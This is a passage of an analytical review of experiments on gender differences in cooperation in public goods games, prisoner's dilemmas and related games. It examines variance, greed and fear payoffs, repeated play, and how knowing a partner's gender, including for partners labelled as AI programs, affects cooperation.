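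The usual measure of such a difference is the variance ratio, which *Gender Differences in the Distribution of Creativity Scores* defines as the men's variance divided by the women's. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and a ratio above 1 means that men vary more. Suppose that out of 100 women, 10 give nothing, 80 give 10 points and 10 give 20. Out of 100 men, 15 give nothing, 70 give 10 and 15 give 20. Both groups average 10 points, but the variance is 20 for women and 30 for men. The ratio is therefore 1.5, although only 10 more men than women give either nothing or 20 points.

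This measure is useful only when people can choose how much to cooperate. If players must either cooperate or defect, the variance depends entirely on the cooperation rate. When 50% of men and 50% of women cooperate, their variances are identical, even if most of the women are responding to what they expect others to do and most of the men have fixed habits. Detecting the pattern in a standard prisoner's dilemma therefore requires a contribution schedule or something like it.

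The authors also examined organisational citizenship behaviour, which is helpful work that goes beyond a person's job. In 28 samples with 13,985 participants, men again varied more than women, which suggests that the pattern isn't limited to laboratory games. But helping a colleague usually involves small, repeated favours among people who know each other, so it is weak evidence of how someone treats anonymous strangers.

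A follow-up study of more than 50,000 people in 97 samples extended the comparison to attitudes towards time and risk and to other social preferences, such as altruism, trust and fairness. The University of Sydney's *Revealed* (2021) reports that men were more often at either extreme of trust, fairness and willingness to take risks. Men and women also differed on average in some of these preferences, while in others they differed only in spread.

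*On the robustness of gender differences in economic behavior* cites a male-to-female variance ratio of 1.25 from this line of research. If preferences followed a bell curve with the same average for both genders, this ratio would put about 7.4% of men more than two female standard deviations from the average, compared with 4.6% of women. A modest difference in spread can therefore make men much more common at the extremes while most men and women remain hard to tell apart. The same paper tested for this pattern in the amounts 259 people invested in a lottery. Investments varied more among males when the researchers grouped people by sex (a ratio of 1.56), but they found no significant difference in variance when they grouped people by gender.

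### What offsets the free-riders

Thöni and colleagues found that men and women cooperated equally on average, even though more men were free-riders, which should lower men's average. Some other difference between men and women must have offset this in their data, and the seven-country data can be used to estimate roughly how large that difference would need to be.

Across Munich and the other six countries combined, men gave about 6.4 points on average and women about 7.3. Among people who gave something but not everything, men and women both averaged about 8.2 points. The share who gave nothing was 15 percentage points higher among men, which lowered men's average by about 1.2 points. The share who gave everything was also 3 percentage points higher among men, which raised their average by about 0.35. Together, these differences left men roughly 0.8 points behind women, or 4% of the endowment,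 which is close to the gap Capraro and Rand found with other participants and other games.

Men's and women's averages would be equal if the surplus of men who gave everything were about 10 percentage points instead of 3. This surplus could be smaller than the surplus of men who gave nothing because typical contributions are nearer to 0 than to 20. A man who gives 20 instead of 8.2 makes up for about 1.4 men who give nothing.

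Unconditional helpers could provide this balance, and Thöni and colleagues' description of altruistic men suggests that they did. But it is hard to find enough of them in Furtner and colleagues' data. A man who wrote 20 in every box might be classified as the "other" type, but women were more common in that type than men. The three Munich men in it gave a total of 20 points, so at most one of them can have given everything.

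Men who are neither selfish nor selfless could also close the gap by giving more than similar women. This might happen where men expect more cooperation from the others than women do, as in the Colombian study, or in repeated games, in which Balliet and colleagues found men more cooperative than women. Furtner and colleagues used only one-shot games, so men and women could cooperate equally on average across a broader set of social dilemmas, even if free-riding were just as common among men in the other games.

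The cost of giving may also affect how men's and women's average contributions compare. In Andreoni and Vesterlund's experiment, men were more generous than women when giving was cheap, and less generous when it was expensive. In the Munich game, a player gives up 0.6 points to give the other three players a total of 1.2. A larger multiplier would make giving cheaper and might raise men's average to women's or above it. Whether the averages are equal would then depend on the payoffs experimenters choose, while the greater spread among men could persist across games.

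Both findings therefore show that men are more common than women among those who give nothing. The findings are harder to reconcile on how many men give a great deal, which determines whether women give more on average.

### Why men might vary more

Thöni and colleagues had predicted the pattern from evolutionary theory, and Volk explains their reasoning in the University of Sydney's account. Men invest less than women in raising children, are less selective about partners and compete more for them. In the evolutionary past, a man therefore had to stand out to attract a partner, while a woman did not. Over many generations, this would have favoured more unusual behaviour among men.

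The argument accounts for altruism more easily than for selfishness. A very generous man may impress potential partners, but a very selfish one would need some other advantage, such as the wealth he keeps. Experiments on modern adults also cannot show how the difference arose. Finding the predicted pattern supports the theory only to the extent that other explanations do not also predict it.

Volk gives one such alternative, which is close to social role theory. Societies may tolerate or even encourage extreme behaviour in men while holding women to narrower standards. To explain both extremes, these standards would have to push women towards moderation in general. If people only criticise women for being selfish, fewer women should give nothing, but there is no reason for fewer to give everything.

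How experimenters recruit participants could add to the difference. If the men in a study come from a wider range of backgrounds or courses than the women, they will vary more for that reason alone. Men and women may also approach the task differently. A player who works out the payoffs will see that giving nothing is best for the individual and giving everything is best for the group, while one who is unsure may give an amount in between. If more of the men in these samples had practice with such calculations, more of them would give nothing or everything. Testing how well each participant understood the game would help check this.

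Evidence on whether the difference is changing can help distinguish biological from social explanations. An evolved difference should change little within a few decades, although new conditions could still affect how it appears. Kotschy and Sunde (2026), in *Gender gaps in patience, risk-taking, trust, and prosociality*, compared people born in different decades, using two surveys that covered 460,000 people in more than 100 countries. Within countries, men and women born later were more alike, both in their averages and in how much they varied. The gaps in averages were about a fifth smaller among people born in the 1980s than among those born in the 1950s.

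Kotschy and Sunde conclude that social factors are probably the main cause of these gender gaps. Their findings are evidence against biology alone determining the difference in spread, but biology may still contribute, since most of the gap in averages remained. They also measured attitudes rather than behavior in a social dilemma. One survey measure combined altruism with willingness to reward kindness and punish unkindness, and the other was whether people consider unselfishness desirable in children. Someone who values unselfishness in children could still fill in a contribution schedule by giving nothing, whatever others contribute.

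## Temptation, fear of being exploited, and repeated play

Men were more likely than women to free-ride in most of the countries where Furtner and colleagues ran their experiment, and in Dorrough and Glöckner's 12-country study, women expected less cooperation than men did. Men may therefore be more tempted to exploit a partner, and women more worried about being exploited. If so, the payoffs should influence which gender cooperates more, even when nobody knows their partner's gender.

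### Greed and fear

A player may defect to exploit a partner who cooperates, a motive that Simpson and Van Vugt call greed, or to avoid being exploited by a partner who defects, which they call fear. They measure the strength of each motive from the payoffs:

greed = T − R

fear = P − S

With the standard payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, greed and fear both equal 1. In the Munich public goods game, both equal 12, the number of points a player gains by keeping the whole endowment. Greed and fear are always equal in this kind of public goods game, because a player loses the same amount by contributing a point whatever the others do. If men responded more to greed and women more to fear, these tendencies could cancel out, and the most common experiments would show little or no gender gap.

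Simpson proposed this explanation in *Sex, Fear, and Greed* (2003). Simpson and Van Vugt later defended it with the same evolutionary ideas about parenting and competition for partners that Volk uses. They argue that women had more to lose from being exploited, and men had more to gain from taking risks. They cite a meta-analysis of 150 studies in which men took more risks than women in 14 of 16 kinds of behaviour. That finding supports the prediction about fear better than the one about greed. Cooperating with a stranger is risky, but a man who defects out of greed takes no risk, because defecting never earns him less than cooperating.

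Testing the explanation requires games that contain only one of the motives. Simpson's Greed Dilemma has these payoffs:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | You 2, partner 2 | You 1, partner 4 |
| **You defect** | You 4, partner 1 | You 1, partner 1 |

If your partner cooperates, you earn 2 points more by defecting. If your partner defects, you earn 1 point whatever you do, so you have no reason to fear being exploited: cooperating can't leave you worse off than defecting would. In Simpson's two experiments with this game, women cooperated far more often than men, and two experiments by Ko Kuwabara produced similar results.

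Simpson also ran a game designed to contain fear but no greed. The results did not support the prediction that women would cooperate less than men. In a follow-up, *Nothing to Fear but Fear Itself* (2005), Kuwabara argued that this game hadn't created any real fear, because it lacked a risk of exploitation. If neither player can gain by defecting against a cooperator, neither has much reason to expect the other to defect. Kuwabara therefore designed the Fear-of-Greed Dilemma, in which only the partner is tempted:

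| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | You 4, partner 2 | You 1, partner 4 |
| **You defect** | You 4, partner 1 | You 3, partner 1 |

If your partner cooperates, you earn 4 points whether you cooperate or defect. If your partner defects, you earn 1 point by cooperating and 3 by defecting. Your partner has the same payoffs as a player in the Greed Dilemma, so you have good reason to worry that they will defect. In this game, men cooperated more often than women.

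| Game | Greed | Fear | Women who cooperated | Men who cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greed Dilemma, Simpson's first study | 2 | 0 | 47% | 22% |
| Greed Dilemma, Simpson's second study | 2 | 0 | 57% | 33% |
| Fear-of-Greed Dilemma | 0 | 2 | 26% | 43% |

Players' expectations about their partners helped explain the gender differences in Kuwabara's experiments. Someone who cooperates in the Fear-of-Greed Dilemma loses 2 points if the partner defects. A woman who sees a 70% chance of defection expects to lose 1.4 points on average, while a man who sees a 50% chance expects to lose 1 point. Women could therefore cooperate less because they expect more defection, even if they mind being exploited no more than men do.

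### Other explanations for the two gaps

Trust games, in which experimenters usually triple the money that one player sends another, provide a much larger test of the response to fear. The receiver can exploit the sender by returning little, but the sender cannot exploit the receiver. *Sex differences in trust and trustworthiness* (2020), a meta-analysis, found that men send more than women. According to the preprint, the trust game data came from 77 papers with 17,082 participants in 23 countries. This fits the idea that women respond more to fear, but the researchers suggest instead that men may have a stronger drive to acquire resources, since sending money that will be multiplied creates more to share.

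The results of the Greed Dilemma have another possible explanation. With a partner who cooperates, a player gives up 2 points by cooperating and the partner gains only 1. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, the player gives up 1 point and the partner gains 2. The men in the Greed Dilemma may therefore have been responding to how much they had to give up for each point their partner gained, like the men in Andreoni and Vesterlund's experiment. Raising T to 6 and R to 4 would test this, because greed would still be 2 and fear 0, but a cooperating partner would gain 3 points when the player gave up 2.

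*Gender Differences in Cooperation* (Molina, Giménez-Nadal and colleagues, 2013) cites an experiment in which women cooperated more than men in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the snowdrift game. The snowdrift game, also called Chicken, swaps the two lowest payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, so a player facing a defector does better by cooperating. That leaves greed as the only reason to defect, so Simpson's account predicts nearly the opposite result, with women cooperating more than men in the snowdrift game and little or no difference in the prisoner's dilemma.

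Spadaro and colleagues' meta-analysis is sometimes relevant to this debate for a different reason: they found that the degree of conflict in the payoffs did not change the gender difference. Meta-analysts often measure this conflict with the K index, which is higher when the conflict is milder:

K = (R − P) / (T − S)

The denominator is the sum of greed, fear and R − P, so K depends on greed and fear only through their total. The standard prisoner's dilemma, the Greed Dilemma and the Fear-of-Greed Dilemma all have a K of 1/3, yet women cooperated more than men in one of these games and less in another, so an analysis based on K could miss the pattern that Simpson predicted. Spadaro and colleagues' result is better evidence against the simpler idea that men and women differ more when self-interest conflicts more with the common interest than it is against Simpson's prediction.

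Payoffs matter for cooperation in general. The meta-analysis *Institutions and Cooperation* used 2,340 estimates from prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games. When players could not communicate and roughly half of all choices were cooperative, raising K from 0.3 to 0.7 was associated with about nine percentage points more cooperation. Moving from an all-female to an all-male sample was associated with about two points less, a difference that was not statistically significant.

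Simpson's and Kuwabara's experiments make it plausible that the payoffs can reverse the gender gap, but they are weaker evidence that greed and fear are the reasons, since the price of helping and players' expectations could produce similar results. Simpson and Van Vugt suggest a test outside the laboratory. When people join a collective project in turn, early contributors risk wasting their effort, while those who come later are tempted to benefit from a project that will succeed without their help. If the theory is right, men should contribute relatively more at the beginning and women relatively more towards the end.

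### Repeated games

The meta-analysis by Balliet, Li and colleagues (2011) found that men cooperated more than women in repeated interactions. Women cooperated more than men in larger groups and in more recent studies, but those two differences disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other features of the studies. The finding about repeated interactions comes from comparing different studies, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment that randomly assigns people to play once or many times.

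Repetition could magnify a small initial difference between men and women. Suppose that 90% of men and 80% of women cooperate in the first round, and that everyone defects permanently once their partner has defected. Cooperation would then last in 81% of all-male pairs and 64% of all-female pairs. The 10-point gap in the first round would grow to 17 points, even though men and women follow the same rule afterwards. This could help explain why Rapoport and Chammah found men more cooperative in pairs that played hundreds of rounds.

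Fear could contribute too. After both players have defected, one of them usually has to cooperate first to restore cooperation, and risks earning only S in that round. If women are more reluctant to take this risk, their pairs will stay in mutual defection for longer. Greed becomes less of an obstacle in repeated play, because a player who exploits a partner in one round may lose that partner's cooperation in later rounds.

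The gender gap can also disappear with experience. In a prisoner's dilemma experiment by Ortmann and Tichy (1999), women cooperated more than men in the first round, but the difference vanished as play continued. Learning is a natural explanation. Men and women may start with different expectations of others or a different understanding of the game, and then see much the same behaviour from their partners. If they base their choices mainly on what they have seen, those choices should become more alike.

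Molina and colleagues looked for the same pattern among 1,229 final-year students from 42 high schools in Aragón, Spain. Each student played over a computer network with 2 to 16 anonymous neighbours. In every round, a student chose either to cooperate with all neighbours or to defect against all of them. A student who cooperated earned 7 points from each neighbour who also cooperated, and a student who defected earned 10. Neighbours who defected earned the student nothing, whatever the student chose, so students had a reason to defect out of greed but not out of fear of being exploited.

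The students kept the same neighbours throughout the first phase and received new ones every round in the second. Each phase lasted more than 50 rounds. Cooperation fell from 50% to 32% during the first phase as the students gained experience, but girls cooperated more than boys on average in every round of both phases. Overall, girls cooperated in 37.5% of rounds and boys in 30.4%.

Learning may explain why a gender gap in cooperation closes, as it did for Ortmann and Tichy's players, but not why one persists for a hundred rounds. Nor does it readily explain why men cooperate more than women in repeated games. If experience only removes initial differences, men and women should end up cooperating at similar rates. Men's higher cooperation needs another explanation, such as a difference in how men and women respond to a partner's defection, or the magnifying effect of repeated play in pairs.

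Molina's result seems to conflict with Balliet's, but the two concern different games. In a pair, a player can reward a cooperative partner and punish one who defects. The Spanish students had to treat all their neighbours alike, so punishing one meant punishing them all, which made reciprocity much less effective. The absence of fear may also have helped the girls cooperate, as it did the women in the Greed Dilemma.

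After adjustment for schooling, siblings and events in the game, the gap was 5.0 percentage points when neighbours stayed the same and 7.3 when they changed. This would be expected if stable relationships increased cooperation more among boys than girls, but the difference is small. All the students also played with fixed neighbours first, so it could equally reflect experience or fatigue.

Molina and colleagues suggest that a genetic factor may explain the gender gap in cooperation, because the gap remained in a statistical model that gave each student a personal baseline level of cooperation. That conclusion does not follow, because the model assumes that unmeasured differences in these baselines are unrelated to gender. It therefore cannot remove differences in upbringing, expectations or attitudes to risk that vary with gender.

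### When cooperation harms someone else

Experimenters can also change the consequences for other people while leaving the players' own payoffs alone. Haucap, Heldman and Rau (2022), in *Gender and Cooperation in the Presence of Negative Externalities*, did this with German students in an online experiment. Two active players each chose a high or low price, while a third person had no choice to make. Charging the high price was the cooperative action:

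| | Partner charges a high price | Partner charges a low price |
|---|---|---|
| **You charge a high price** | You €14, partner €14 | You €8, partner €16 |
| **You charge a low price** | You €16, partner €8 | You €10, partner €10 |

Greed and fear were both €2 throughout. In one treatment, the passive person always received €6. In the other, that payment fell to €3 if both active players charged the high price, much as customers lose when companies form a cartel.

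Women cooperated significantly less than men when cooperation harmed a third person. Women cooperated more when it caused no such harm, and the researchers found no gender difference in that case. In a second game, which revealed the other active player's gender, age and length of study, women's cooperation remained low, and men cooperated less once they knew their partner was a woman.

The higher rate among women in the treatment without harm is better evidence than the lack of a gender gap there. Only about two thirds of that treatment's 159 participants were active players, so the experiment could reliably detect a gender gap only if it was larger than about 25 percentage points. The result therefore doesn't establish whether men and women would cooperate equally when no one else is affected.

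Haucap and colleagues attribute the difference to women who were especially prone to guilt or shame. They measured these traits after the games by asking participants how they would react in nine everyday situations. Having just risked harming someone may have changed their answers, which leaves some doubt about the explanation. But concern for the third person would be a sensible reason to defect, so a woman who defected in this game may have been as considerate as one who cooperated in a game without a victim.

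Fairness may matter even when no outsider is involved. In *Normative conflict and the gender gap in cooperation*, Nikiforakis, Reuben and Stüber analysed data from three published studies in which members of some groups benefited unequally from cooperation. Women cooperated significantly less than men in those groups, but there was no significant gender difference when everyone benefited equally. Unequal benefits make it harder to agree on what each person should contribute, but they also change the players' own payoffs, unlike the harm to a passive person. Women may therefore have been responding to their incentives as well as to unfairness.

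### Are women more sensitive to context?

Researchers often explain these shifting results by saying that women respond more to context. *Sex differences in cooperativeness* describes the literature as showing that men depend less on context, and Fox and colleagues suggest that women may respond more to their partners' needs and behaviour. Drouvelis and colleagues summarise a review by Croson and Gneezy, which found that women cooperated more than men in some experimental designs and less in others.

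The gap between women's and men's cooperation can change because women behave differently, because men do, or both. Suppose that women cooperate 50% of the time in two games, while men cooperate 40% of the time in the first and 60% in the second. Women would lead by 10 percentage points in the first game and trail by 10 in the second, even though only the men behaved differently between games. To find out which gender responded more, researchers need to compare the change in women's cooperation with the change in men's.

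Such comparisons need large samples. In an experiment with 50 women and 50 men in each of two conditions, if about half of all players cooperate, the difference between the women's change and the men's change has a standard error of 14 percentage points. The true difference would have to be about 40 points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Researchers can easily find a significant change among women but not among men, even when both genders respond equally.

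*The Impact of Praise on Cooperative Behavior in Three-Player Public Goods Games* concludes that praise influences women more than men, but its evidence is mixed. Under public praise, women increased their contributions more than men between two rounds, but men contributed more in the first round. The main statistical model found no significant gender difference in how contributions changed. These results offer little support for a general gender difference in sensitivity.

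Other evidence is mixed. Harm to a third person seems to affect women more, while Balliet's comparison suggests that repetition may encourage men more. The greed and fear experiments found a gender gap in each game, but they don't show which gender would behave differently if the payoffs changed. Their results are compatible with men being more sensitive to one feature of a game and women to another.

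The most precise comparison comes from Rand, who pooled 31 studies that used time pressure or other methods to encourage intuitive decisions. Among all participants, including those who had not followed the instructions, encouraging intuition raised women's cooperation by 1.1 percentage points more than men's (95% interval −1.6 to 3.9), so a large gender difference in the average response is unlikely.

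An earlier analysis by Espinosa and Kovářík found that the effect depended on gender, but it used only two of these 31 studies. Rand concludes that the earlier finding was probably a false positive. The multi-laboratory replication also found no gender difference in the effect of time pressure on cooperation.

In dictator games, encouraging intuition significantly increased giving only among women, and the gender difference in this effect was significantly larger than in the cooperation games. If women were simply more sensitive to such pressures, the same difference should have appeared in both kinds of game.

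## What changes when players know each other's gender

In Balliet and colleagues' meta-analysis, pairs of men cooperated more than pairs of women (d = 0.16), but women cooperated more than men in mixed-sex pairs (d = −0.22). In games where about half of all players cooperate, these are gaps of 8 and 11 percentage points.

Two theories can each explain one of these gaps. Social role theory fits women's lead in mixed pairs. It holds that people expect women to be kinder and less selfish than men, and Drouvelis and colleagues explain that such stereotypes are more likely to come to mind when men and women meet. The evolutionary argument fits the lead for pairs of men. It holds that men benefited from broad alliances with other men, whereas women benefited from a few close relationships and from choosing their partners carefully. Fox and colleagues consider the evidence for this argument mixed.

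Both explanations require players to know their partner's gender. According to Bazazi and colleagues, players in most earlier studies did not, and only a few studies tested whether knowing it made a difference. In anonymous one-shot games, the gap in cooperation between men and women should be the same in same-sex and mixed-sex pairs, but in the meta-analysis it reversed. The reversal must come from experiments in which players knew each other's gender, from repeated games, or from other differences between the experiments that used each kind of pair.

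Men cooperated 8 percentage points more than women in same-sex pairs, and women cooperated 11 points more than men in mixed pairs. If the same men and women had produced both gaps, they would have cooperated more with men than with women, by 9.5 points averaged over men and women, whatever the exact rates. For example, men might cooperate 54% of the time with men and 44.5% with women, while women cooperate 55.5% of the time with men and 46% with women. In two more recent experiments, in which players did know their partner's gender, they cooperated more with women.

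### Eye contact at a street festival

In September 2017, Cigarini and colleagues ran a prisoner's dilemma at FiraTàrrega, a performing arts festival in the Catalan town of Tàrrega. They set up two stations in the main square, almost 100 metres apart. At one, 374 visitors played anonymously with a randomly chosen partner. At the other, 290 visitors looked into their partner's eyes for 30 seconds before playing. Of these visitors, 200 played at both stations, with different partners. Earning more points gave players a better chance of winning festival tickets worth €30. Before choosing whether to cooperate, players guessed what their partner would do, with no reward for being right.

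About 84% of players cooperated at each station, and eye contact made no significant difference among the people who played at both. The results after eye contact varied with the pairing, however:

| | Players | Expected their partner to cooperate | Cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women facing women | 106 | about 85% | 83% |
| Women facing men | 67 | 92% | 84% |
| Men facing women | 67 | about 88% | 92% |
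| Men facing men | 50 | 72% | 76% |

Men facing men expected the least cooperation and cooperated least. They were 20 percentage points less likely to expect cooperation than women facing men, a significant difference. Women behaved almost the same towards men and women.

The researchers call men's greater cooperation with women significant, but its p-value was 0.075, above the usual threshold. They say they corrected for the number of comparisons, and a single test of the same numbers would give a value close to 0.01. But the 50 men facing men formed only 25 pairs, and two people who have just looked at each other for half a minute may influence each other's choices. The experiment therefore provides suggestive evidence that men cooperate less with men than with women. The researchers also did not know whether partners were already acquainted, and passers-by could watch, which may have affected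 men and women differently.

Women facing men predicted their partner's choice correctly 91% of the time, but this is weak evidence for Cigarini and colleagues' suggestion that the women used eye contact to read men's intentions. Because 92% of those men cooperated, a woman could have done just as well by always predicting cooperation. Even if the women's predictions had been unrelated to what each man did, they would have been right about 85% of the time. With only 67 predictions, the difference between 85% and 91% could easily be due to chance.

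### Partners with gender labels

Bazazi and colleagues showed participants a written gender label and an icon instead of a person. The 223 women and 179 men cooperated at these rates with partners they believed were human:

| | Partner labelled female | Partner labelled male |
|---|---|---|
| **Women** | 69% | 38% |
| **Men** | 54% | 40% |

Both genders cooperated more with women than with men, men by 14 points and women by 31. The researchers describe women's preference for female partners as homophily, a tendency to favour people like oneself. Homophily cannot explain why men also favoured women, but women's preference may have been larger because they favoured their own gender in addition to sharing a general preference for women.

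Participants cooperated with 62% of supposedly human partners labelled female, 52.5% of those labelled non-binary, 49% of those labelled as not identifying with a gender, and 39% of those labelled male. The female label therefore seems to have raised cooperation and the male label to have lowered it, although a partner described as having no gender is not the same as one whose gender is unknown.

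### Distrust and exploitation

Participants also predicted each partner's choice, so the researchers could distinguish those who exploited a partner they expected to cooperate from those who defected when they expected the partner to defect, whether out of distrust or selfishness.

Bazazi and colleagues report that 49% of defections against female partners were exploitation, compared with 18% of defections against male partners. These percentages can mislead, because participants defected against men much more often. Converting them into shares of all choices, with human and AI partners combined, gives a clearer picture:

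| Out of 100 choices | Female partner | Male partner |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cooperation and cooperated | 53 | 29 |
| Expected cooperation and defected (exploitation) | 20 | 11 |
| Expected defection and defected (distrust or selfishness) | 21 | 49 |
| Expected defection and cooperated | 6 | 11 |

Participants expected cooperation from 73% of female partners and only 40% of male ones. When they expected a partner to cooperate, they cooperated about 72% of the time and exploited the partner about 28% of the time, whether the partner was a man or a woman. Women were exploited more often because more participants expected them to cooperate.

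Expectations can also account for nearly all of the difference in cooperation. Participants cooperated with 59% of female partners and 40% of male ones. If they had expected cooperation from men as often as from women, but had otherwise responded to male partners as they actually did, they would have cooperated with about 58% of them. This calculation assumes that expectations drive choices, but some participants may have decided to defect against a man first and then justified it by predicting that he would defect too.

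Participants expected a gap of 33 percentage points between female and male partners' cooperation rates, about seven times the actual gap of 4.7 points (53.9% for women against 49.2% for men, when playing with supposed humans). The researchers consider these expectations justified because the women in their experiment did cooperate more than the men, but participants greatly overestimated the difference. Such a mistake is harmful because two people who would both cooperate with a trusted partner may defect against each other.

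### Partners labelled as AI

Participants also cooperated more with female-labelled partners when they believed the partners were AI programs. Women cooperated with 61% of female-labelled programs and 44% of male-labelled ones, while men cooperated with 48% and 36%, respectively. Overall, the gap in cooperation between female and male partners was 15 percentage points for AI and 23 for humans. Gender labels may matter less for AI partners, but a difference of this size between the two gaps could also be due to chance.

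The experimenters told participants that the programs had learned by watching humans and playing one another, and that each program then had to identify with a gender based on that experience. Participants could therefore have treated the gender label as information about how a program had learned to play, so their behaviour does not establish that they thought of the programs as women and men.

Participants cooperated with AI almost as often as with humans (49% and 52%, not a significant difference), but their defections against AI were more often exploitative. They had expected the other player to cooperate in 41% of their defections against AI and 30% of their defections against humans. Exploitation made up the largest share of defections against AI programs labelled female.

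Bazazi and colleagues suggest that giving AI a gender can increase cooperation with it, because people in earlier experiments cooperated significantly less with genderless AI than with humans. They base this on a comparison between different experiments. Testing it directly would require assigning some participants to play with gendered AI and others with the same AI without any mention of gender.

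Players' beliefs about a partner can also affect cooperation in repeated games. In *When Trust Collides*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 15 men and 15 women play 50 rounds against each of three opponents, described as a human, a rule-based program and a language model. All three were actually the same language model, but participants' cooperation depended on the description. Men and women differed in how long they took to decide. The experiment had too few participants to reliably detect a modest gender difference in cooperation.

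### Why the experiments disagree

Each of the two newer experiments contradicts both gaps in the meta-analysis. In the table below, a positive number means that men cooperated more than women or, in the last column, that players cooperated more with men than with women.

| | Pairs of men compared with pairs of women | Men compared with women in mixed pairs | Male partners compared with female partners |
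|---|---|---|---|
| Balliet and colleagues (converted to points) | +8 | −11 | +9.5 |
| Cigarini and colleagues | −7 | +8 | −7.5 |
| Bazazi and colleagues, human partners | −29 | +16 | −22.5 |

The gaps between men and women that Cigarini and colleagues found are small enough to be due to chance. The gaps Bazazi and colleagues found are too large for that, so the evidence that conflicts with the meta-analysis comes mainly from their experiment. They describe their findings as consistent with the meta-analysis, and women did cooperate more than men overall. But when partners were of different genders, men cooperated more than women.

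Explicit gender labels may have made the differences unusually large. Participants met eight labelled partners in quick succession, so they could easily guess that the experimenters were interested in gender. Some may have treated men and women differently because that seemed to be expected. The researchers could check this by looking only at each participant's first labelled partner, but with about 50 people per label, they could detect only a very large difference.

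A preference for women also appears when people see faces. In *Social overshadowing*, Telga, Alcalá and colleagues (2023) showed British participants photographs of men and women whom other people had rated as similarly trustworthy. Before playing a trust game, participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to cooperate with each person. In three experiments with 190 participants in total, the average rating was 4 to 5 points higher for women's faces, and this preference did not differ significantly between male and female participants. The small difference supports the suspicion that the written labels exaggerated the effect, although these were ratings rather than choices with money at stake.

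Labels cannot be the whole explanation, since players in other experiments who knew their partner's gender favoured male partners. In Haucap and colleagues' pricing game, men cooperated less after learning that their partner was a woman, although cooperation in that game could harm a third person. *Gender and Cooperation in Children* reports experiments in Colombia and Sweden in which children contributed significantly more when facing a boy (4.45 units on average) than when facing a girl (3.80). Across the two countries combined, boys paired with boys contributed about 4.5 units and girls paired with girls about 3.6. In mixed pairs, girls contributed about 4.4 and boys 4.0. These results reproduce both of Balliet's gaps, although neither country's results alone clearly established an effect of the partner's gender.

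Recruitment is a more serious problem for the meta-analysis than for the newer experiments. The meta-analysis's same-sex and mixed-sex pairs may have come largely from different experiments, with different games and participants, in which case the 9.5-point preference for male partners might not exist in any single experiment. Bazazi and colleagues avoided this problem by having each participant play with partners under every label. Recruitment could still have affected the overall gap between their male and female participants, but not the difference in how each participant treated men and women.

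Repetition could explain why pairs of men cooperated more than pairs of women in the meta-analysis. Both newer experiments used one-shot games, whereas the meta-analysis also covered repeated games, in which men cooperated more than women. A 2010 conference version of the meta-analysis describes men becoming more cooperative than women after several rounds, and Pedrazzini and colleagues cite evidence that men, but not women, cooperate more when they interact repeatedly with the same group. In anonymous, one-shot games like Capraro's, women's cooperation was 4.5 points higher than men's, so pairs of women would have cooperated more than pairs of men. If a third of the same-sex experiments had been like his, men would need to have led by about 14 points in the rest to produce an average lead of 8 points.

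Repetition does less to explain why women cooperated more than men, by 11 points, in mixed pairs. Capraro's results suggest a gap less than half that size, even if every mixed-sex experiment had been anonymous and one-shot. Stereotypes could have widened the gap in experiments where players knew each other's gender. But Bazazi's participants saw their partner's gender in every labelled round, and in those rounds women cooperated less than men in mixed pairs.

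A change in attitudes since the older experiments seems a weaker explanation, although Cigarini and Bazazi collected their data in 2017 and 2023. Balliet and colleagues found no trend over time in women's cooperation relative to men's after adjusting for other features of the studies. Their finding leaves open whether people's treatment of male and female partners changed.

In experiments at a Catalan street festival and online in Britain, men cooperated less with men than with women. But women cooperated with 84% of men at the festival and 38% in the British experiment. Differences between the participants could partly explain this gap, since festival visitors expected most men to cooperate, while the British participants expected most men to defect. Festival players also made eye contact for half a minute, which may reassure a player more than a label does, and they competed for theatre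 tickets, while the British participants earned money.

Neither pattern is reliable enough to be a general rule. The most plausible reasons that pairs of men cooperated more in the meta-analysis are repeated play and differences in recruitment, so that result is a poor guide to how a stranger's gender affects a single decision. Bazazi's experiment tests that effect more directly, but the very large gaps it found may depend on its British participants and conspicuous labels. Gender may also matter less when players know other things about a partner. *Nationality dominates gender in decision-making in the Dictator and Prisoner's Dilemma Games* found no consistent preference for one's own gender when players knew a partner's gender and nationality. An experiment that randomly assigned people from the same population to one-shot or repeated games, with or without knowledge of their partner's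 gender, would settle much of the disagreement. If a partner's gender does affect cooperation, who meets whom could change how much a whole population cooperates.

### When players can misstate their gender

Online, people can often choose which gender to present to others. Drouvelis and colleagues tested how this possibility affects cooperation. They recruited 966 people, of whom 686 were students in Britain and Singapore and 280 took part online, and randomly assigned them to four treatments:

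| Treatment | What players learned about gender |
|---|---|
| Blind | Nothing |
| True gender | Their partner's real gender |
| Opportunity to misrepresent | One player in each pair could misstate their gender, and the partner knew this |
| Randomly assigned gender | One player in each pair received a true or false gender at random, and the partner knew this |

The last treatment helps to separate the effect of choosing to lie from the effect of uncertainty. A player who is randomly assigned a false gender hasn't chosen to deceive anyone, but their partner still has reason to doubt the gender they see.

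Cooperation was 10 to 12 percentage points lower when players could misstate their gender than when they learned their partner's true gender or learned nothing about it. Because the drop was about the same in both comparisons, revealing players' true gender probably had little effect on average cooperation, though it could have raised cooperation in some pairs and lowered it in others.

Players who chose to misstate their gender were about 32 percentage points more likely to defect than players in the blind and true-gender treatments. This gap doesn't measure the effect of lying, because players chose whether to lie, and those already planning to defect may have been more willing to do so. The 10-to-12-point fall is better evidence of cause and effect because it comes from comparing everyone in one randomly assigned treatment with everyone in another.

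Liars may not account for all of that fall. Only one player in each pair could lie. If half of those players had lied, and each liar had been 32 points more likely to defect, average cooperation would have fallen by 8 points. Drouvelis and colleagues report that players who could not lie also defected more when their partner might be lying.

That reaction is surprising because the Golden Balls game is not a strict prisoner's dilemma. A player whose partner steals gets nothing either way, so stealing is only weakly dominant. Stealing earns a player £10 more than splitting if the partner splits (greed), but it doesn't protect them from a loss if the partner steals (fear).

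A player whose dishonest partner steals wins nothing either way, but can keep the partner from winning the whole pot by stealing too. The extra defection may therefore reflect anger at being deceived or a wish to stop a liar from profiting. Players may instead have felt less obliged to treat a dishonest partner fairly, and so been more willing to exploit them. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, suspicion would also give players a financial reason to defect, so cooperation might fall further.

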